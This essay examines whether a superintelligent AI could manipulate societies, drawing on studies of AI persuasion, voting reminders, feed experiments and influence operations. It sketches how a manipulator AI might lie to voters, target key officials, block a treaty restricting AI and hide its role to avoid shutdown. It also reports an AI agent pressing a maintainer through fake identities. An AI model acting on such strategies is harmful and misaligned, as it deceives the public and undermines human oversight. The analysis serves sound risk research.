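If a superintelligence understood the brain well enough, it might find a picture or phrase that made people do something they would never normally do. Image-recognition programs have a weakness of this kind. After correctly identifying an elephant in a photograph, a program can be made to label it a clock with high confidence by slight changes to the pixels, while a person sees only an elephant with faint noise.

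In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found that image changes that mislead machine vision also have a small effect on people. They showed participants two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph might not contain one. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants leaned towards the version that a machine would rate as more cat-like, but the bias was only about 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no influence. When the researchers instead briefly flashed a more heavily altered picture and asked what it showed, the changes raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

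These results make it less likely that tricks that work on machines will work equally well on people. They don't rule out stronger effects from images designed for people, because the researchers designed theirs to fool artificial networks. To design an image for a human brain in the same way, an AI would need an accurate model of that brain or a large number of trials on that person.

### AI against expert persuaders

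*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) is the largest comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

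The expert human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group won up to £1,000. One group was made up of the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

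| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, or by 6.0 counting only the experiment they took part in. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

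Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Even the AI, the best persuader in the study, failed to convert most opponents, on topics that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. At that rate, a manipulator would have slightly less than an even chance of changing one particular opponent's mind. But if it needed only 100 converts out of 1,000 opponents, and could get them all to talk for a quarter of an hour, it would very probably succeed, at least until people had time to reconsider.

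### Why the AI did better

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

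Limiting the AI also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive they were. This is only a correlation between group averages, and the limited AI differed in speed as well as length, so the claims may not be the whole cause. But participants' ratings also suggest that the claims mattered. Participants rated the limited AI's arguments as much weaker and said they learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

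Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false (a correlation of 0.05). A manipulator willing to lie could therefore keep inventing claims, although a false one can cause trouble later if someone checks it.

This advantage may be smaller in other settings. In a face-to-face conversation or a phone call, nobody can take in 300 words at once. The participants were also paid to read what their partner wrote, and the partners didn't know each other. A union organiser who has worked alongside bus drivers for ten years might do much better against an AI at persuading them than a champion debater did at persuading strangers.

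### Whether predicting the individual matters

On this explanation, the AI doesn't need to know how a particular person will react. The researchers divided participants into 49 groups by age, politics, personality and other traits, and the AI beat the human persuaders by a clear margin in 45 of them. Predicting each person's reactions can add little to an approach that already works on nearly everyone.

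Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation in a study published in *Science* in 2025. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. Giving a model information about the person, or training it to use such information, made it more persuasive by less than 1 percentage point. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and further training for persuasion made some models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

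Trials published in *Nature* in December 2025 tested whether chatbots could sway voters. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The chatbots mostly relied on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to. The difference between countries also shows how much the effect depends on what people have already heard, since Americans already had strong opinions about Trump and Harris.

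The evidence that personalisation increases persuasion is mixed. In an experiment with 900 people by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters only when it knew the other person's age, education, politics and a few similar facts. When it had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human. But in a 2024 experiment with more than 8,500 people, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader.

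The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from advertising. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported on Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used people's Likes to guess traits such as whether they were outgoing or reserved, and showed them advertisements written for one type or the other. Advertisements that matched people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

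Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not proper randomised experiments. Facebook's software learns to show each advertisement to the people in a target group who are most likely to respond. Outgoing people who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have differed from outgoing people who saw the other one, which could explain some or all of the difference in sales. Even if matching did raise the purchase rate by half, it gave a shop almost no control over any one customer, because so few people bought anything. In the largest campaign, for beauty products, about 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people who saw an advertisement made a purchase, or about one in 8,000.

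A rough calculation shows when personal predictions would be worth having. Suppose an AI has several messages that work equally well on average, but each one's effect varies independently between people, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points. The AI's predictions of these personal differences correlate with the real ones at *r*, and it sends each person the message that looks best for them. With two messages to choose from, the average gain over sending everyone the same message is

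gain = *rs*/√π ≈ 0.56*rs*.

If *s* is 3 points and *r* is 0.2, about as good as the digital twins in Peng's studies, the gain is 0.3 points. Perfect predictions would raise it to 1.7. With 100 messages, the gain would be about 2.5*rs*, or 1.5 points with the weak predictions and 7.5 with perfect ones. A superintelligence that understood individuals far better than current models do could therefore gain a lot from personalisation, but only if people differ this much in what persuades them. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck compared 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects that varied little with the message or the person seeing it. If that is generally true, *s* is small, and even perfect predictions would add little.

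An AI in a conversation can also do without a forecast, since it can wait for the person's objection and answer it. In the *Science* study, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Some of this advantage may come from the extra time and information, but a conversation also lets the AI adjust its argument after each reply, as in feedback control. If a driver writes that he can't afford to strike, the AI can address that concern without a model of his finances.

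### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect on the 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

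Earlier studies had found more lasting changes, but they followed participants for less time. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. That AI was arguing for what was true, and each participant first explained what they believed and why, so it could respond to their reasons.

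A manipulator that needed people's agreement only on the day of a vote could talk to them the evening before, but one that had to keep a society on its side would need to keep talking to them. Suppose a conversation moves people by 13 points, 40% of the effect remains a month later, and the AI repeats the conversation every month with full effect each time. Attitudes would eventually settle into a cycle, about 13/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points above their starting level just after each conversation and about 9 points above it just before the next. But nobody has shown that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. People may get bored or suspicious, or may already have heard the arguments. Rivals could also talk to them in between.

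### Costly acts

In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants talked by text to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When participants received another £1 four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

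This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But it's easy to give away a pound you have just received, and most people approve of helping children, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade someone to give up a month's wages. Changing people's opinions may also require different methods from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

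### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to be little better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, because they thought humans were already close to the limit of persuasion. Hackenburg's results are evidence against that reason. In text conversations, AI clearly beat debaters and canvassers who had years of experience, large rewards and time to prepare, and coaching did not close the gap. The humans seem to have been held back by how fast they could write, which is not a constraint for machines.

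But the prediction is still untested. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't count gifts to charity. Sabour's participants chose options that would have harmed them, but the harm was imaginary and no human manipulator tried the same task. The players in the reward games lost a few cents, but there was again no trained human for comparison.

The closest test so far is a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, who paid people for correct answers to quiz questions while either an AI or another person tried to influence them by chat. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, the AI misled people more often than the humans did, and the people it misled earned less. The human persuaders had a financial incentive, but they were ordinary online workers, not trained experts. The AI convinced people that wrong answers were right, so they thought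 they were acting in their own interest and never knowingly accepted a loss.

An AI might persuade a driver to vote against a strike that would benefit him by falsely telling him that the company was about to go bankrupt. The lie would probably work less well if he had a lot to lose, because people check more carefully when the stakes are high, or if a colleague could show him the company's accounts. Researchers can't easily measure how well such lies work, because in a realistic experiment the people who believed the AI would suffer a serious loss.

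## Attempts to influence whole populations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can sometimes check what people did, because American states keep public records of who voted, though not for whom. Companies and campaigns have also run randomised trials far larger than any university could pay for. These trials measured how much one message, feed or advertising campaign changed a population's behaviour or opinions. Most of the effects were small.

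### A message to 61 million people

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed a reminder to vote to nearly every American adult who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared three groups. About 60 million users saw the reminder with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw it without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million of these users in voting records.

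People who saw a Facebook voting reminder with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect. Each close friend who received the version with faces raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 points, while more distant Facebook friends made no difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. Facebook repeated the experiment in 2012, and AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) reports that close friendships were again important in getting people to vote.

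In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, far fewer than the 340,000 that Facebook's reminder added. But the extra votes were spread across the whole country, and the reminder didn't favour either party. To help one candidate, Facebook would have had to show it only to that candidate's supporters.

Suppose a platform does this in a state with 6 million voters, and 2 million of the candidate's supporters see the reminder. An effect of 0.39 points gives her 7,800 extra votes, which is more than 14 times the Florida margin but only 0.13% of the total. If her supporters' friends make the effect five times larger, she gains 0.65%. Suppose also that the polls show a tie, and that the margin on election day follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. The direct effect then raises her chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, and the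 larger effect raises it to about 56%. To give her a 95% chance, the platform would have to add 6.6 points to her margin. Small effects can decide close elections, but a manipulator can't know in advance which elections will be close enough.

### Campaign contact

Getting supporters to vote is easier than getting people to change sides. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertising in American elections, and added nine of their own on home visits. Across the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months of a general election changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows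 for at most one in 175.

Campaigns had a larger effect when they contacted people earlier, averaging 2.1 points when researchers measured it immediately, though the confidence interval just included zero. The effect had disappeared when researchers measured it again later. On ballot measures, campaigns shifted votes by 3.2 points on average. Kalla and Broockman explain the difference by noting that, near a general election, most voters have already heard both sides and can vote for their usual party. A strike ballot is more like a ballot measure, since bus drivers have no party label to go by, so an AI might influence it more easily than a presidential election.

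Working America, which carried out the home visits, found an exception by running trials early in the 2016 campaign to learn which kinds of voter responded. It then concentrated on those voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition would have. These voters had been hard to identify beforehand, so trying the message on people worked better than predicting their reactions. But the method found persuadable groups only in some elections.

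### Changing what people see

A social media company can also influence people by choosing what appears in their feeds. During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook, let outside academics test this. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months, the researchers showed some of them fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% for users whose feeds stayed the same. The change had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the candidates.

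Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect just below that size would be small for any one person but could still matter in an election. If opinion on a question is evenly split and follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move nearly 5 people in 100 from one side to the other.

In another part of the project, Facebook and Instagram showed some users the newest posts first instead of using an algorithm to rank them. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

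These experiments may have come too late to detect the algorithm's influence, because the participants had already used the platforms for years. A 2023 study of 4,965 X users supports this explanation. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the algorithmic feed changed users' political views and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) says the researchers had suspected that first exposure has a permanent effect. Users who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists and continued to see their posts after switching back, so turning an algorithm off may reveal little about the effect of turning it on.

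Feeds can also affect feelings quickly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find hostile political posts on X and move them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, so a manipulator with access to people's browsers wouldn't need to own the platform.

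The 2020 project also tested political advertising. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports experiments with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The average Facebook user would otherwise have seen 23 a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns mostly showed their advertisements to people who already supported them, and nearly half of the presidential advertisements were requests for money.

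Advertising is so cheap that it can be worth buying even if its effect is too small to detect. Allcott and colleagues estimated that $1,000 of advertising gained about 14 net votes, but the true figure could be anything from slightly below zero to 30. At 14 votes per $1,000, gaining the 537 votes that decided Florida in 2000 would have cost about $38,000. But both parties can buy advertising at that price, and neither knew beforehand that the election would depend on so few votes in Florida.

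### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed much more than these trials found. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a New York audience that the company had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The company advertised thousands of pieces of data on each of about 230 million Americans, and said campaigns could use its profiles to write messages for each type of person. In 2018 journalists revealed that an academic's personality quiz had collected data for the company from Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Many people concluded that Cambridge Analytica had won the presidency for Donald Trump and the 2016 referendum for Brexit.

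The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, seized Cambridge Analytica's servers and reported on them in October 2020. Her investigators found mostly well-known methods and widely available software. The company seemed to have exaggerated how much data it held, and some of its own staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The investigators found no significant involvement in the 2016 EU referendum campaign, but they found serious failures to protect people's data. The Commissioner had already fined Facebook £500,000.

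The UK Information Commissioner investigated whether anyone had broken data law in the Cambridge Analytica case, so her report doesn't show how many votes the company changed. The best evidence on accuracy comes from Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican nomination, which hired the company before Trump did. The New York Times reported in 2017 that in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters Cambridge Analytica had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. It also reported that the company never used its personality profiles for Trump. The most famous example of manipulation by prediction therefore mainly shows that a company could get personal data and convince campaigns that it was useful for predicting voters.

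### Influence operations that use AI

Governments and companies also run covert campaigns with fake accounts. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that such campaigns can mislead people using only true facts. The best-studied case is Russia's effort on Twitter before the 2016 American election. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and that most of these users were already strong Republicans. They found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

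AI makes such campaigns cheaper to run. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda website with Russian links that had begun using a language model to write its articles. After the change, the site published more articles on more subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. The same year, Anthropic reported that a company selling influence to political clients had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

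OpenAI has published similar reports, and most of the operations it has described reached few real people. In February 2026 it reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. AI companies are reporting on the misuse of their own products, and they can only describe operations they have caught, so more skilful ones may have reached more people unnoticed.

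To test how well AI persuades people, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In a draft released in April 2025, they reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had said they suspected an AI. But unlike most voters, people on that forum have asked for counterarguments. When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the test, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the study.

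### Systems meant to foresee dissent

In August 2025 the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had studied leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents describe a system that follows debates on social media, builds profiles of individuals and uses AI to write messages tailored to them. They refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and to files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building psychological profiles or a network of fake accounts. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted its system to do, but nobody has published a test of how well the profiles predicted people's behaviour or whether the messages changed any minds.

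Other systems are meant to warn the police about particular people. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for one. The system would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority) whom the police considered high-risk. The proposal doesn't show that anyone built the system or that its warnings would have been correct.

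Police in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, have used such a system for years. According to leaked documents that journalists published in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested another 706. These figures don't show how accurate the system was, because nobody can learn what the detained people would have done if free. A government willing to lock up thousands of harmless people to stop a few opponents doesn't need accurate predictions, and it is controlling people by force rather than by manipulation.

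### Whether a superintelligence would do much better

All these campaigns relied on people or on fairly weak AI, so their results don't set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. It could continuously test messages on millions of people, control the channels they rely on for information, concentrate on a few powerful individuals, and correct its mistakes as it went.

Working America's success is good evidence that continuous experiments work. But detecting small effects takes very large experiments. If half of all people would do something without any message, an experimenter needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a message that raises this share by 1 percentage point. An effect of 0.1 points requires about 3.9 million in each. A better model of people would help here, because good predictions of what each person would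 have done anyway would reduce these numbers.

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for an election to see whether its messages had changed how people vote. Elections come only once every few years, and ballots are secret. In the meantime, it could measure clicks or stated opinions, but these can mislead it. In the Facebook experiment, adding friends' faces to the reminder raised clicks on the "I Voted" button by 2.08 percentage points but voting by only 0.39. An AI that chose its messages by counting clicks could end up with the ones that were best at getting people to say they had voted, even if other messages would have got more people to vote.

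Controlling the channels may be a bigger advantage. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. They estimated that access to NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by about 9 percentage points, far more than any effect in the Facebook trials. The parties were new and people had few other sources of news. An AI that supplied most of a population's news and advice could be in a similar position, especially on questions where people don't yet have firm opinions.

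It might lose that position if it used its power too openly. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that China's blocking of Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests led many users to install software for getting around censorship, and that these users then also visited sites China had blocked for years. A manipulator that changed feeds only slightly could avoid this reaction but would probably also have less effect. And people would still talk to their close friends, who accounted for most of the extra votes in the Facebook experiment.

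Rivals can also weaken such control. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that a message does little when people have already heard the other side. AI's advantage over human persuaders would matter less if the other side had an equally good AI. People might also stop believing strangers if they learned that many of those they met online were machines. That would hinder an AI trying to start a movement, but help one trying only to keep people from organising.

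A superintelligence might not need to persuade the public if it could influence a minister, a general or the head of a company. It could study one person for months and put as much effort into influencing her as a campaign puts into a city. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used fake identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. People have succeeded with a similar tactic. From 2021, someone calling himself Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux computers use, while other accounts that were probably fake complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan more control, and in February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that ran the tool. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about a month later because his logins were taking half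 a second longer than usual.

The attackers chose a target whose decision nobody else had to approve. A minister usually needs the agreement of colleagues, officials, courts and eventually voters, any of whom may refuse or ask awkward questions. But needing approval only protects against an AI that is trying to get something done, not one that is trying to block it. If all 20 governments must approve a treaty to restrict AI, and an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each to refuse, it has an 88% chance of stopping the treaty. A superintelligence would find it much easier to prevent a society from acting than to make it carry out a complicated plan.

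The last advantage, feedback control, works badly if the measurements arrive late. Suppose an AI wants to keep support for a policy at 60%, and each week it corrects a fixed share *k* of the latest gap it has measured, using figures that are *d* weeks old. The gap in week *t* then follows

gap(t + 1) = gap(t) − *k* × gap(t − d).

The gap shrinks as long as *k* is below 2 when there is no delay, but a four-week delay lowers that limit to about 0.35. If the AI corrects more than that, it keeps responding to problems it has already fixed, and support swings further from 60% each time. It could correct more gently, but then an opponent would have more time to act. A superintelligence could partly solve this by estimating current support from older figures, so prediction would again be useful, though only a few weeks ahead.

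To correct its mistakes, a manipulator must also be able to keep acting. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Intelligence files described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. Nobody has shown how many votes it gained him, but within two weeks the constitutional court annulled the election. Officials barred him from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan, a centrist, won in May 2025. If the campaign worked, its success led people to investigate it. A superintelligence might hide its part better, but a surprising result would still make people look for a cause.

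### Helbing's argument from complexity

Dirk Helbing, who studies crowds and other social systems, argues that no central power can steer a modern society successfully, even with a superintelligence. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015), he considers a state that combines surveillance, manipulation and coercion. He thinks such a state could probably run a society, but expects that this "would not work well and not for long".

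Helbing argues that the world may change faster than a machine can learn about it, and that records of the past are a poor guide to tipping points, where the most important changes happen. He also thinks manipulation damages the society that the machine depends on. Crowds often make good judgements because people gather information separately and their errors cancel out. If a manipulator pushes everyone in the same direction, the errors no longer cancel, and eventually nobody, including the machine, has reliable information. People also become more alike, which leaves fewer new ideas for dealing with a crisis. Helbing compares this loss of diversity to the loss of species in an ecosystem and expects it to lead to instability and often war.

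An experiment supports part of this. In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Helbing and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts such as crime figures. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers became more alike but no more accurate on average. Kuran describes a similar problem in Eastern Europe, where governments that punished honest opinions no longer knew what people thought. Helbing is less convincing when he says that companies' predictions of individual behaviour seem to be right in more than 90% of cases. He cites no test, and the studies of life outcomes found far lower accuracy.

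Governments have controlled whole societies for decades using only human informants, censors and police. The Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years, and one family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Such control has worked badly for the people living under it. South Korea's income per person is more than 20 times North Korea's. But North Korea's rulers have kept power anyway, and a superintelligence might likewise not care whether the society it controlled was rich or inventive.

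Helbing's argument is strongest against a machine that tries to plan everything. A manipulator could instead steer only one or two things. Central banks do something like this. They can't predict an economy in detail, but the US Federal Reserve kept inflation fairly close to 2% for most of the 25 years before the pandemic by adjusting interest rates every few weeks. Then inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, after the Fed had spent much of the previous year calling the rise temporary. A central bank can recover from such a mistake because people let it keep its powers. A manipulator that lost control for a year might not get it back if people used that time to find out what it had been doing and shut it down.
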